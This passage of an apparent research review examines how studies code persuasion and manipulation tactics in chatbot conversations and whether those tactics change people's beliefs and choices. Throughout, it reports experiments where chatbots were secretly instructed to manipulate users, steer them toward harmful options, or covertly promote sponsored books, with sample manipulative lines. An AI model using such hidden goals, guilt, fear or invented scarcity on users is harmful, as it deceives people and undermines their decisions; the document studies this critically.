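*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks*, from August 2026, used a language model to code persuaders' plans, which ordinary transcripts lack, as well as their messages. The persuaders were language model agents in small simulated social networks, instructed to win other agents over on policy questions such as a carbon tax. Each agent wrote its plan as a rationale before it wrote its posts and comments. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini then labelled the rationales, posts and comments for Cialdini's original six principles. Two people checked its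 labels on 50 of the posts and comments.

| Principle | Change from plans to texts (percentage points) | Text labels judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| Social proof | −35.1 | 91% |
| Commitment | −15.6 | 90% |
| Authority | −8.6 | 90% |
| Liking | −7.9 | 81% |
| Scarcity | −4.7 | 89% |
| Reciprocity | +2.5 | 83% |

Social proof appeared in 84.8% of plans but only 49.6% of texts. If the labels are right, the agents carried out at most 59% of their plans to use it in the text, and fewer if some texts used it without a plan. They did not make up for this by liking or reposting other agents' messages. Reciprocity was rare in both, at 14% of plans and 16.5% of texts.

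Labelling errors could explain part of the fall in social proof from plans to texts. A line such as "more cities are trying this" takes more judgement to label than a plan to cite group support. But the human checkers rejected only 9% of the text labels for social proof. Even if every rejected label had missed an appeal, the principle would appear in about 59% of texts, still 26 percentage points below its rate in the plans. The plan labels are less certain because the checkers reviewed only the texts.

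Errors matter more for reciprocity. The model found it in 16.5% of texts, and the checkers rejected about the same percentage of the labels for reciprocity (17%), so the true rate could be well above or below 16.5%. Across all six principles, the checkers judged 87.3% of the labels correct.

A coder who saw only the messages would therefore badly underestimate how often the agents planned to use social proof. If the labels are right, the agents also used reciprocity without planning to in at least 2.5% of messages. These mismatches make it hard to apply accounts of manipulation that depend on the manipulator's aims, such as Noggle's and Klenk's, to a transcript. Access to the plan helps, but the model wrote the plan too, and it may leave out other influences on the message. It is safer to treat a code as a description of the message than as evidence of intention.

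Rates also varied by topic. Among the GPT persuaders, authority appeared in 81% of messages about technology and AI policy but only 7% of those about cultural norms. An average rate for "AI persuasion" would therefore mostly reflect which topics the researchers chose.

### Appeals that models miss

Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues tested five models on 746 short dialogues that 11 annotators had coded using the taxonomy of 58 techniques. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, on the Polish version of the dialogues. Of the categories it assigned, 65% matched the annotators' labels, a measure called precision. But it found only 34% of the categories that the annotators had marked, which is its recall. The F1 score combines the two:

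$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.65 \times 0.34}{0.65 + 0.34} \approx 0.45$$

Claude's F1 for individual techniques was only 0.31, and it never correctly identified 11 of them. In English it missed 14 entirely. The models did worst on the "context" category, with an average F1 of 0.07, and also scored poorly on consistency. Human coders had found consistency easy to identify in blogs, where it meant mentions of promises, but this taxonomy includes sequences of growing requests.

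These scores probably understate what a model coder can do now. Much stronger models have replaced the ones tested, and the set-up discouraged models from finding appeals. The researchers told them not to look too hard, since a text might contain no influence, although annotators had found at least one technique in 703 of the 746 dialogues. The researchers also counted uninterpretable answers as "none". Each model could choose techniques only from the categories it had already picked, so if it missed a category, it also missed every technique in it.

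The human labels were incomplete as well. Each annotator looked for techniques in only two categories, and the researchers used GPT-4o's guesses to choose which texts each annotator saw. A model could therefore lose marks for correctly finding a technique that no annotator had looked for. In one respect the test was easier than real conversation, because the researchers had used a model to make the manipulation in many of the dialogues more obvious.

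Low recall is easy to overlook when people check a model's work. Someone who reviewed only the categories that Claude assigned would find about two-thirds of them correct, but wouldn't see that Claude had missed two-thirds of the categories that were present. *Belief Cascades* avoided this problem by having its checkers judge "absent" labels as well as "present" ones.

### Confirming a label and choosing one

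The donation study and the agent study both relied on verification, in which people judge a label they have been shown. This is a weaker check than blind coding, in which the checker reads the text and the codebook and chooses a label before seeing anyone else's. *Belief Cascades* calls its human evaluation blind in the sense that the checkers didn't know which model had written each message, but they could see whether GPT-5-mini had marked each principle as present or absent.

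Verification is easier to pass than blind coding, partly because several labels may fit the same turn. *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* gives this example of guilt induction: "Kids are dying from hunger every minute. Don't you want to help stop that?" An expert who sees the label "guilt induction" would probably accept it. Without seeing the label, the same expert might choose moral appeal, fear appeal or emotional appeal, which are all on the list, and that would count as a disagreement.

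The study's figures suggest that this happened. The expert confirmed 84% of a sample of Qwen3's labels. If every turn had one right label and each of the three models found it 84% of the time, all three would agree on at least 52% of turns. They agreed on only 34.1%. Either the other two models were considerably worse than Qwen3, or the expert accepted some labels that another careful coder would not have chosen. The comparison is rough because the sample gave rare strategies extra weight.

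The researchers also ran a tougher test, using 300 of these dialogues that people had already coded with a different list of strategies. After they reduced both lists to three broad types, the model's labels matched the human ones with a kappa of only 0.51. *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (2025) likewise found low agreement between a GPT model and the human labels for this collection. Its researchers considered the human labels noisy, although the original coders had agreed fairly well, with an alpha above 0.70. Low agreement alone doesn't show whether the model or the human coders were wrong.

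Seeing a model's label can also change a checker's own label. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested this in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* by having 410 crowdworkers code quotes from community conversations by theme. When the workers saw no suggestions, their majority labels overlapped with 40% of GPT-4's. When other workers saw GPT-4's suggestions first, the overlap rose to between 81% and 87%. GPT-4's average F1 score rose from 0.47 to 0.79, although its labels were the same in both tests.

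The suggestions also changed the findings. Unaided workers found "Basing decisions on data", a theme about why people got vaccinated, in 4 quotes, while workers who saw text suggestions found it in 19. Workers with suggestions weren't faster, although they had to answer an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were.

*Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) provides counterevidence. Two annotators checked a model's sentiment and emotion labels on 40 text fragments, and agreement was between 70% and 80%. When they worked without seeing the model's labels, agreement fell only slightly, but the work took about 50% longer, so the researchers kept showing the labels. This test was much smaller and the annotators had no formal definitions, so it is weak evidence about a codebook with 41 strategies. Experts may resist suggestions better than crowdworkers do, but the 84% and 87.3% figures would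 probably still be lower if the coders had not seen the model's labels.

*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), which studies how chatbots respond when users disagree with them, used a better design. A second expert labelled 100 replies without seeing the first expert's labels or the model's. On a four-way code for what happened to the chatbot's original claim, the model agreed with a human about as well as the two experts agreed with each other (kappa 0.52 and 0.54). But where the two experts agreed, the model matched them only 44.9% of the time. This rose to 85.2% when the researchers reduced the code to whether the chatbot had kept or dropped its claim.

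Researchers can use a model's suggestions after people have coded blind. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), annotators recorded their own judgement before they saw the model's. The model sometimes identified examples they had missed. This order lets researchers measure agreement before the model can influence annotators, and then lets annotators correct their oversights.

### When several models agree

Some projects run several models and treat their agreement as evidence that a label is right. This works well only if the models make different mistakes. Models learn from much of the same text, which may include many loose popular accounts of Cialdini, so several of them could easily make the same mistake about what counts as authority. Their agreement would then be weak evidence that they had followed the codebook.

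Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured shared errors on a different task, choosing the better of two answers. If the errors of $n$ judges have an average correlation of $\rho$, the judges provide about as much independent evidence as this smaller number:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Ten judges, made by giving five small open models two prompts each, had an average correlation of 0.21, so they were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent judges.

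Using models from different developers may not make their errors much more independent. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies shared errors about as strongly as three of Google's Gemini models did. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared error among models from the same developer, so the evidence is mixed. Both studies found that more accurate models tended to share more of their errors. Hossain and colleagues got more independent evidence by mixing leading models with weaker ones, though the mixed group's majority vote was not always the most accurate. Results may differ for persuasion codes, so the exact figures shouldn't be applied to them.

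Errors shared by all three models could affect even the finding about guilt. Each model was given up to five earlier turns, which could include the other person's replies. If all three were more likely to code a line as guilt when it followed a refusal, they would find guilt more often in dialogues that were already likely to end without a donation. The 23-point gap could then appear with every model even if guilt had no effect on anyone.

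Disagreement between models is more useful because it can point to ambiguous text. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 13 models disagreed more with each other on texts where human coders also disagreed. *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026) found that, in descriptions of rituals, models generally did worse on features that human coders found hard to agree on.

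It therefore makes sense to send disputed turns to human coders first. But they should also blind-code a random sample of the turns on which every model agreed, including those the models left unlabelled, because mistakes shared by all the models would otherwise go unnoticed.

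## Codes that build pressure or falsehood into the definition

Neutral codes describe how a chatbot tries to persuade, but someone still has to decide which appeals were wrong. Researchers can try to avoid that step by defining each code to cover only the wrongful form of a principle. A coder would then ignore a true count of the airline seats left, but mark an invented count, or a true one that the chatbot uses to bully the traveller. If this worked, counting the labels would measure manipulation directly. Much depends on the definitions, which vary widely between researchers.

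### Seven tactics in invented conversations

In *ChatbotManip*, Contro, Deol and colleagues (2025) use seven tactics from the 2018 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation: peer pressure, reciprocity pressure, guilt-tripping, gaslighting, emotional blackmail, fear enhancement and negging. Negging means making people feel bad about themselves and implying that only compliance will help. They chose these tactics partly because ordinary people already understand terms such as "peer pressure".

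One of three language models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro or Llama 3.1 405B) wrote both sides of each conversation, so no real users took part. The researchers gave the model a scenario, a list of possible outcomes, the outcome to steer the user towards and a tactic. Some prompts named no tactic and told the chatbot only to be persuasive, or only to be helpful. In one scenario, an assistant that helps families through airport security had to use guilt to sell them a fast pass. Other scenarios involved career choices, past referendums and controversial opinions.

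Seven paid annotators, who had all scored 100% on a screening test, then rated 553 conversations. They rated each tactic, and a general statement that the AI agent was being manipulative, on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". To test detection software, the researchers counted a tactic as present if its average rating was at least 4. If the scale ran from 1 to 7, a rating of 4 is neutral, so some conversations may have counted as manipulative when the annotators were undecided.

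### Peer pressure, favours and obligation

*ChatbotManip* defines peer pressure as suggesting that people who refuse will seem less worthy or appealing to their friends or peers. If a phone company's chatbot writes, "Most people choose this plan," it is using social proof but not peer pressure, because the message doesn't threaten the customer's standing with anyone. The message would fall outside the peer pressure code even if the company had made the claim up.

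"Your friends will think you're cheap if you keep that phone" is peer pressure, but it isn't social proof under the rule given earlier because it doesn't report anyone's choice. Since some peer pressure falls outside social proof, a researcher can't find the rate of honest social proof by subtracting the peer pressure count from the social proof count.

Reciprocity pressure stays closer to Cialdini's principle. The manipulator does the target a small favour before making a request, "in order to engender a feeling of obligation to comply". The order of events is the same as in the neutral rule, and only the purpose makes it wrongful. The favour doesn't have to be fake or unwanted, so the mattress chatbot's free guide would count if the shop offered it to make customers feel they owed something.

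The definition doesn't cover mixed motives. A shop may want to help people with bad backs and also hope they feel grateful enough to buy. Annotators could reasonably disagree about whether this is reciprocity pressure or good service.

### Agreement and detection

Three annotators rated each of 100 conversations so that the researchers could measure agreement. Contro and colleagues also tested several language models as detectors, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with an overall F1 of 0.62. The table's last column gives the estimated F1 of one annotator scored against another.

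| Code | Alpha | AC1 | Gemini's precision | Gemini's recall | Gemini's F1 | Annotator's F1 (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer pressure | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Reciprocity pressure | 0.29 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| General manipulation | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

The estimates come from combining the two agreement coefficients. Let $D$ be the share of paired ratings on which annotators disagreed, and let $u = 2q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the share of "yes" ratings. For yes-or-no labels,

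$$\alpha \approx 1 - \frac{D}{u} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{AC1} = 1 - \frac{D}{1-u}$$

For reciprocity pressure, these equations give a $u$ of about 0.27 and a $D$ of about 0.19. Annotators would have said yes about 16% of the time and agreed on 81% of ratings. But when one annotator saw reciprocity pressure, another would have seen it only about 40% of the time, compared with 68% for peer pressure. I'd expect this from the definitions, because the text shows a threat to someone's standing but usually doesn't show the purpose of a favour.

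These estimates are rough because they assume that both coefficients came from yes-or-no labels. The published figures for gaslighting, an alpha of 0.38 and an AC1 of 0.24, don't fit that assumption. $u$ can't exceed 0.5, so AC1 shouldn't be noticeably lower than alpha.

If the estimates are even roughly right, Gemini agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with each other. Much stronger models now exist, but they can't score much higher against labels that people apply so inconsistently. The 0.91 for general manipulation is also less impressive than it looks, because most of the conversations were manipulative by design and software that answered "yes" every time would have scored at least 0.8.

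### Chatbots told only to persuade

Annotators judged 84% of conversations manipulative when the prompt assigned the chatbot a tactic, 75% when it asked only for persuasion, and 10% when it asked the chatbot to be helpful. The template gave the chatbot an outcome to argue for in every case, so having a goal doesn't explain the difference.

The low figure for helpful conversations also shows that the annotators weren't calling everything manipulative. But the 75% could mean either that the models used manipulation when told to persuade or that the annotators regarded any hard sell as manipulation, and the ratings don't show which. The conversations were also scripts in which one model played both the seller and the customer. The same model then scored how well the script represented the assigned approach, which may have encouraged it to exaggerate.

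The most common tactic in the persuasion-only conversations was gaslighting, at 56%, followed by fear enhancement at 27% and guilt-tripping at 26%. In everyday use, gaslighting means making people doubt their memory or sanity, but *ChatbotManip* defines it as causing people to doubt their own judgement, so that they rely more on the manipulator's advice. A chatbot that correctly tells a user "That interest rate is higher than you think" could meet this definition, so the 56% probably includes a good deal of ordinary disagreement.

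### Social conformity pressure and false urgency

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, list and define ways AI systems persuade, and suggest using the definitions to prompt a model to detect manipulation. They argue that a chatbot can't apply peer pressure in the strict sense because it can't belong to anyone's peer group, so they replace it with "social conformity pressure". A chatbot might warn that a user's social circle will disapprove, claim that most of society would oppose the user's decision, or "make statements about what most other people do in a given situation".

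That last example brings "Most people choose this plan" into the code, even if it is true. A health chatbot that accurately says "Most people with this sprain are walking normally within two weeks" could also qualify, although this is useful for the patient to know. El-Sayed and colleagues probably didn't intend this, since elsewhere they define manipulation as exploiting biases or misrepresenting information in ways likely to harm someone's decision-making, and they treat relevant facts as rational persuasion. A coder would need to know whether the general definition overrides the example.

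They acknowledge that the distinction is hard to maintain in practice, giving the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise but also shames a client about their body.

The 2024 list has no entry for false urgency or scarcity. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study whose eight codes draw on that list, includes false urgency and defines it as pressuring people into a decision "by emphasising a limited timeframe or creating a sense of scarcity". Despite the name, the definition doesn't require the deadline to be false. If a chatbot tells a taxpayer "Your return is due on Friday, so please do it tonight", a coder who follows the definition might mark it, but one who follows the name would not. They might also disagree about an invented deadline that the chatbot mentions once, without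 pressuring the user.

The 2026 study also narrowed social conformity pressure to "creating pressure" to conform to the norms of a person, a group or society. The table applies the different codes to the phone company's messages.

| Message | Social proof (neutral rule) | Peer pressure (*ChatbotManip*) | Social conformity pressure, 2024 | Social conformity pressure, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Most people choose this plan" (true) | Yes | No | Yes | Probably not |
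| "Most people choose this plan" (invented) | Yes | No | Yes | Probably not |
| "Your friends will think you're cheap" | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

None of these codes depends on whether the claim is true. The three wrongful forms all concern pressure, so a made-up claim about what most people think or do counts as manipulation only where a true one would.

### Principles without a wrongful form

The next table shows which of Cialdini's principles have a wrongful form in each list. The match is approximate because neither list was designed around his principles.

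| Principle | *ChatbotManip* | El-Sayed and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | Reciprocity pressure | None |
| Commitment and consistency | None | None |
| Social proof | Peer pressure, in part | Social conformity pressure |
| Authority | None | Fake expertise or false authority |
| Liking | None | None, though flattery and claimed similarity appear under "trust and rapport" |
| Scarcity | None | None in 2024; false urgency or scarcity in the 2026 study |
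| Unity | None | None, though misrepresentation of identity covers some false claims |

*ChatbotManip* therefore has codes for the wrongful forms of only two of the seven principles. Its most serious omission is probably authority. If a health chatbot invents a consensus among surgeons, annotators can label the conversation manipulative but can't label the reason, unless they apply the gaslighting label too broadly. Social proof and authority were the two most common principles in *Mind What You Ask For*, so a codebook without authority could miss much of chatbot persuasion.

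One conversation in the dataset shows the problem with leaving out scarcity. A navigation assistant called RoadBuddy, told only to persuade, offers a driver a paid upgrade. When he asks for a free alternative route, it praises the premium service instead, with "exclusive routes that are not available to regular users". It later explains that limiting access keeps those routes fast. The model that wrote the conversation listed scarcity among the techniques in a closing note, but the annotators had no such code. They might have chosen fear enhancement, because RoadBuddy also warns that drivers on the free routes will get stuck in traffic.

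El-Sayed and colleagues treat liking differently, grouping politeness, shared interests, praise and sycophancy under "trust and rapport", which they rate as an intermediate risk of harm. They think some risk is unavoidable because AI systems can't have the feelings or bonds that such remarks imply. But a single label would put "Thank you for explaining" in the same group as "You're my favourite person to talk to", so the number of remarks given that label would be a poor measure of wrongdoing.

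"Othering", which may seem the nearest entry to unity, means setting an in-group against outsiders and attributing bad qualities to them. A chatbot can exploit group membership without insulting anyone, as in "We nurses know what a double shift feels like". That claim fits better under misrepresentation of identity, which includes a chatbot's claims to be human. But this label would miss a false claim about the company behind the chatbot, such as "We're a local family business".

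Neither list includes a wrongful form of commitment. A chatbot might treat a casual remark as a promise, or use a series of small requests to lead someone to a purchase they would have refused at the start. Guilt-tripping covers some of these cases, but not a friendly series of growing requests.

A missing code can also make a chatbot look safer than it is. Suppose a company trains its chatbot to avoid all seven tactics in *ChatbotManip*, and the chatbot starts inventing deadlines instead. Counts of those tactics would fall, but customers would be no better off. The company might notice the problem from the general manipulation rating, but it wouldn't know from the rating what to fix.

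### Longer lists and stricter rules

Newer codebooks fill some of these gaps. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) built a chat interface that warns users when a chatbot is manipulating them. Their first version used 17 tactics, including flattery, scarcity and appeal to authority, grouped into emotional, cognitive and social pressure. Although several names are neutral, the interface presented every tactic as manipulative. This was reasonable there because the chatbot was secretly pursuing a harmful goal. On an ordinary medical chatbot, the same warning beside "Most knee surgeons would try physiotherapy first" could put patients off good advice.

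The 17 tactics come from *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), whose taxonomy separates identifying manipulation from judging its morality. This separation is useful because a coder can record that a chatbot is using a tactic without deciding how wrong it is, and people who disagree about the ethics can still use the same labels.

*SCI-Defense* (2026) shows how to write a pressure rule for authority. It deals with product descriptions written to influence AI systems that rank products, so its results don't directly apply to conversations with people. A model scores authority, social proof and scarcity from 0 to 1, with instructions not to treat "ordinary, factual mentions" as manipulation. One plainly stated safety certificate scores at most 0.2. Several endorsements together, such as "certified by 5 labs, trusted by experts", score at least 0.7. Under this rule, a chatbot that cites one relevant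 source would score low. But a truthful description of a product that passed tests at five laboratories could score high, while a description with a single invented certificate might score low.

### Judging purpose and truth from a transcript

The main objection to all these codes is that coders have to judge things a transcript doesn't contain. They need to know why the chatbot offered a favour to apply reciprocity pressure, and whether its expertise is real to apply false authority. In *ChatbotManip*, many of the facts don't exist. RoadBuddy, for example, is fictional, so nobody can check whether it has exclusive routes or whether they are faster. Researchers who want to test codes for falsehood on invented conversations have to decide the facts beforehand and show them to the coders.

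Akbulut and colleagues found that coders struggle with borderline cases even when the codes mostly concern pressure. Their model judge was right 94.8% of the time on clear examples labelled by experts, but it matched human labels only 57.3% of the time on a harder set. In a small comparison using samples from the harder set, agreement (alpha) was 0.15 between the experts and the model, and −0.046, slightly worse than chance, between the experts and ordinary people. The researchers say the tactics "lack precise linguistic markers".

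The harder set makes the problem look worse than it would be in everyday use, because it contained only replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, which left out the obvious negatives. Still, an alpha of 0.15 makes it hard to support the researchers' suggestion that the model captured a more stable view of manipulation than ordinary people did.

Defenders of these codes can reply that pressure is often visible in the text. A coder can see that "Your friends will think you're cheap" threatens the user with embarrassment for refusing, and the annotators' agreement on peer pressure supports this. Where a definition depends on purpose, researchers can replace that criterion with something visible. For example, they could mark reciprocity pressure only when the chatbot mentions its favour while making a request, as in "After I wrote you that guide, could you at least leave an email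 address?" Coders would probably agree more often, although they would miss unspoken favours like the McDonald's balloons.

I find this reply convincing for pressure but not for falsehood. Coders can catch a few lies from the text alone, such as a chatbot's claim to sleep on its side, or a "last room" that is still available after someone has supposedly booked it. But however the code is worded, coders who have only the transcript can't tell whether the mattress shop really has four left, so they should leave the truth of such claims undecided.

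## Experiments that link coded tactics to what people do

Suppose one hotel chatbot mentions scarcity in 40% of its replies and another in 4%. Researchers can't tell from these figures which chatbot's scarcity messages fill more rooms, because travellers may ignore constant warnings but notice an occasional one. To measure the effect, researchers also have to record what people believe or choose after seeing the appeal, and compare the results with those of similar people who didn't see it.

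Even that comparison can be misleading if the persuader chooses when to use a tactic, as may have happened with guilt in the charity dialogues. Randomly assigning people to chatbots avoids this problem. Three recent projects did this with chatbots given different instructions, recorded people's choices and coded at least some of what the chatbots wrote.

### Gemini with and without manipulative cues

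The largest study is Google DeepMind's, from March 2026, in which Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with 10,101 people. The experiments covered public policy, finance and health, each in Britain, the United States and India. The researchers' working definition of manipulation is influencing people's decisions by "deliberately circumventing or depreciating their capacity to reason". On this view manipulation is harmful even when it fails, so they separately measured how often the chatbot tried it and how often people changed their minds.

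Participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. One policy question in Britain was whether police should be able to use live facial recognition in public. In finance, people divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one, and in health they compared two invented supplements. Chance then put each person in one of three groups:

- The cards group turned over cards whose arguments favoured one side.
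- The hidden-goal group exchanged at least five messages with Gemini 3 Pro, which had secret instructions to argue for one side, but without deceiving anyone or inventing misinformation.
- The cues group talked to the same model, which had a hidden goal and instructions to use specific manipulative cues.

Afterwards, people gave their opinion again and could act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus pay for a cause or a trial of the supplement.

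The researchers looked for eight cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, othering and maligning, doubt about the user's environment, doubt about the user's own perception, false promises, social conformity pressure, and false urgency or scarcity. Doubt about the environment means undermining trust in other people or in institutions such as the news media. Only social conformity pressure and false urgency or scarcity closely resemble Cialdini's principles.

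The table covers people who began on the opposite side from their cards or chatbot. It shows how many of them changed sides.

| Subject | Cards | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

In policy and finance, the chatbot clearly changed more minds than the cards did, but the instruction to use cues added only three or four points, which could be chance. In health, the instruction added a clear 14 points, although the hidden-goal chatbot had done no better than the cards there.

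Akbulut and colleagues also measured two kinds of action and whether people strengthened a view they already held. That makes four measures on three topics, or twelve comparisons between the two chatbot groups. The cues group was significantly ahead in only three but at least slightly ahead in all twelve, which looks more like a small advantage than none. The researchers mention a ban on deception only for the hidden-goal group, so some of the advantage may have come from false claims rather than from guilt or fear.

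### More cues, but few extra changes of mind

In the policy conversations, 30.3% of Gemini's replies to the cues group contained at least one cue, compared with 8.8% of its replies to the hidden-goal group. Even so, hardly any more people changed sides in the cues group than in the hidden-goal group.

Akbulut and colleagues counted cues only in the public policy conversations, because they had validated their model judge only on that subject. They tested it on 499 chatbot turns, using labels from crowdworkers, experts and themselves. On the harder replies, human coders rejected about 30% of the cues it reported. Nobody knows whether cues explain the 14-point gap in health, because the health conversations have no cue counts.

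Fear, othering and guilt were the most common cues. For social conformity pressure and for false urgency or scarcity, the researchers chart only each cue's share of all the cues found, not the percentage of replies that contained it. Because three cues were more common, neither can have made up more than a quarter of the total.

Rates rose to 64.5% and 22.3% when a second language model played the participant. This may be partly because the researchers could give harsher instructions when no real person was reading. Still, the increase suggests that scripted conversations like those in *ChatbotManip* contain more manipulation than real users would encounter.

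Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to end with the person agreeing with the chatbot or acting on its advice. Those with othering or doubt about the environment were more likely to end in a change of belief. The researchers conclude that the frequency of cues does not consistently predict success. These links don't prove that any cue helped or hurt, because Gemini may have appealed to guilt after the person resisted. The researchers report no link for either of the cues closest to Cialdini's principles, and they left out cues with 150 or fewer observations.

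In the health experiments, the cards showed invented reviews from a focus group, such as "Worked in 2 hours!", and changed more minds than the cards on finance or policy. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that people found the reviews more appealing. A coder would mark many of these reviews as social proof, so the health chatbot may have looked weak partly because the cards already used one of Cialdini's principles. Health, finance and policy differ in too many other ways for this comparison to test the effect of social proof.

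Beliefs and actions didn't always change together. On health and policy topics, Indian participants strengthened their existing views less often than British and American participants did, but they were more willing to act.

### Tactics that sold books

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (April 2026) found a much larger effect on a choice that participants believed was real. The researchers asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to pick a book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495. They chose a random fifth of the books shown to people and marked them as sponsored, so the sponsored books were no better on average than the others. Participants used either a search page or a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

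| What people used | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books first | 22.4% |
| Chatbot with sponsored books first and neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote sponsored books | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them without the user noticing | 40.7% |

Switching from search to chat made little difference unless the chatbot was promoting something. Disclosure hardly helped, and the drop from 61.2% to 55.5% could be due to chance. This gives reason to doubt that making influence visible also makes it easy to resist. Under Susser and colleagues' account of manipulation as hidden influence, the labelled and unlabelled chatbots would be very different, but customers responded to them in much the same way.

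The researchers wrote eleven codes for the chatbot's tactics, six for promoting a book and five for putting readers off one. Two researchers independently coded 75 book descriptions and agreed with an average kappa of 0.87. Three language models then coded all 1,207 conversations in which the chatbot promoted books, and a code counted only if all three models assigned it. On the same 75 descriptions, the models' joint codes matched the human ones with an average kappa of 0.88.

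Only one code, social proof, comes directly from Cialdini's list. It applies when the chatbot uses a book's popularity or its readers' reactions as a reason to read it. "Personalization" applies when the chatbot links the book to tastes the user has mentioned. This resembles Cialdini's principle of commitment, but matching a stated preference is usually just good service. Praise from critics might otherwise count as authority, but it goes under "embellishment" if the coder can't verify it.

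The coders could check some claims against each book's catalogue entry, which gave its rating and number of reviews. If a chatbot inflated a rating, the coders marked the claim as "hard fabrication" instead of social proof.

The table shows seven of the codes. The second column gives the difference between the chatbot's use of each tactic for sponsored books and for other books when it had plain instructions to promote. The last column gives an estimate of how much more likely people were to choose a sponsored book if the chatbot used the tactic entirely in that book's favour than if it treated all books alike.

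| Code | Difference in use (percentage points) | Human kappa | Link with choice (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive amplification (gushing praise) | +96 | 1.00 | −8.0, not significant |
| Personalization | +65 | 0.91 | +11.8 |
| Embellishment | +43 | 0.82 | +4.3, not significant |
| Social proof | +33 | 0.85 | −2.6, not significant |
| Hard fabrication | +3 | 1.00 | −16.3, not significant |
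| Active hedging (warnings and caveats) | −55 | 0.82 | +20.9 |
| Understated description | −42 | 0.67 | +18.9 |

The chatbot praised nearly every sponsored book, so there was too little variation to tell whether praise affected what people did. The tactics most strongly linked to what people did were ones it used against the other books, such as adding caveats or describing them in a flat sentence. A coder using only Cialdini's principles would have missed both of these tactics.

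Social proof was common but had no detectable link with choice. The 95% confidence interval runs from −10.9 to +5.7 points, which makes a large benefit unlikely but does not rule out a small one. The coders' agreement on this code (kappa = 0.85) is also less reliable than it looks. With one disagreement in 75 descriptions, that kappa means one coder found three examples and the other found the same three plus one more.

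These links have the same weakness as those in the Google DeepMind study, because the chatbots chose their tactics during the conversation. A model might have mentioned a book's popularity mainly to readers who seemed unconvinced. Some chatbots were randomly assigned to hide their intentions, but that instruction changed several tactics at once. It halved the gap in personalization and nearly removed the gap in understated description, so the fall to 40.7% can't be attributed to either change.

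### A hidden goal with and without a list of tactics

A smaller experiment tested whether giving a manipulative chatbot a list of psychological tactics makes it more effective. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) assigned 233 people to one of three GPT-4o agents. The neutral agent tried to help the user. The hidden-goal agent tried to steer the user towards a harmful option. It scored 100 points if it succeeded and none if the user chose the best option. The tactics agent had the same goal and scoring, plus a list of established manipulation strategies.

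Participants considered imaginary decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to deal with criticism at work. They rated four options before and after a conversation of at least ten turns. The table shows how often they switched to a harmful option.

| Type of decision | Neutral agent | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Emotional | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |

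(The paper's abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3% for the neutral and hidden-goal agents in finance, which doesn't change the conclusion.)

The list of tactics therefore added nothing to the rate of harmful choices, but it may have made the agent's hidden motive easier to notice. In the financial conversations, 28.9% of people who talked with the tactics agent mentioned signs of a hidden motive without being asked, compared with 13.2% for the hidden-goal agent. In the emotional conversations, the figures were close, at 9.7% and 8.1%.

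These results don't rule out an effect of the tactics. The hidden-goal agent was also told to choose a strategy before each reply, and GPT-4o can use tactics such as flattery without being given a list. Sabour and colleagues report the mix of tactics only for the agent that had the list, so the two agents may have behaved in much the same way. With about 39 people per agent for each type of decision, and three decisions each, the experiment was also too small to show whether the tactics raised or lowered the harmful rate by ten points.

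The result provides even less evidence about single principles. The tactics agent used urgency, the tactic closest to scarcity, in 3.0% of its financial replies and 0.3% of its emotional ones. It relied far more on making people feel good, a tactic found in 29.8% of its financial replies and 45.8% of its emotional ones.

A large effect on choices does not by itself show manipulation. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, asked people to choose between two index funds, one plainly better than the other. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of good choices by more than 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund cut it by almost 30 points. The chatbot influenced people just as strongly when they knew it came from a bank with an interest in the outcome.

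### How users receive an appeal

All these results are averages, which can hide opposite reactions to the same appeal. In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) draw on their own reading of conversations with DebunkBot, a chatbot that Thomas Costello and colleagues built to argue people out of conspiracy theories. Surveys before and after the conversations had shown that the chatbot changed beliefs, but Wardle and her co-authors wanted to know why some people resisted.

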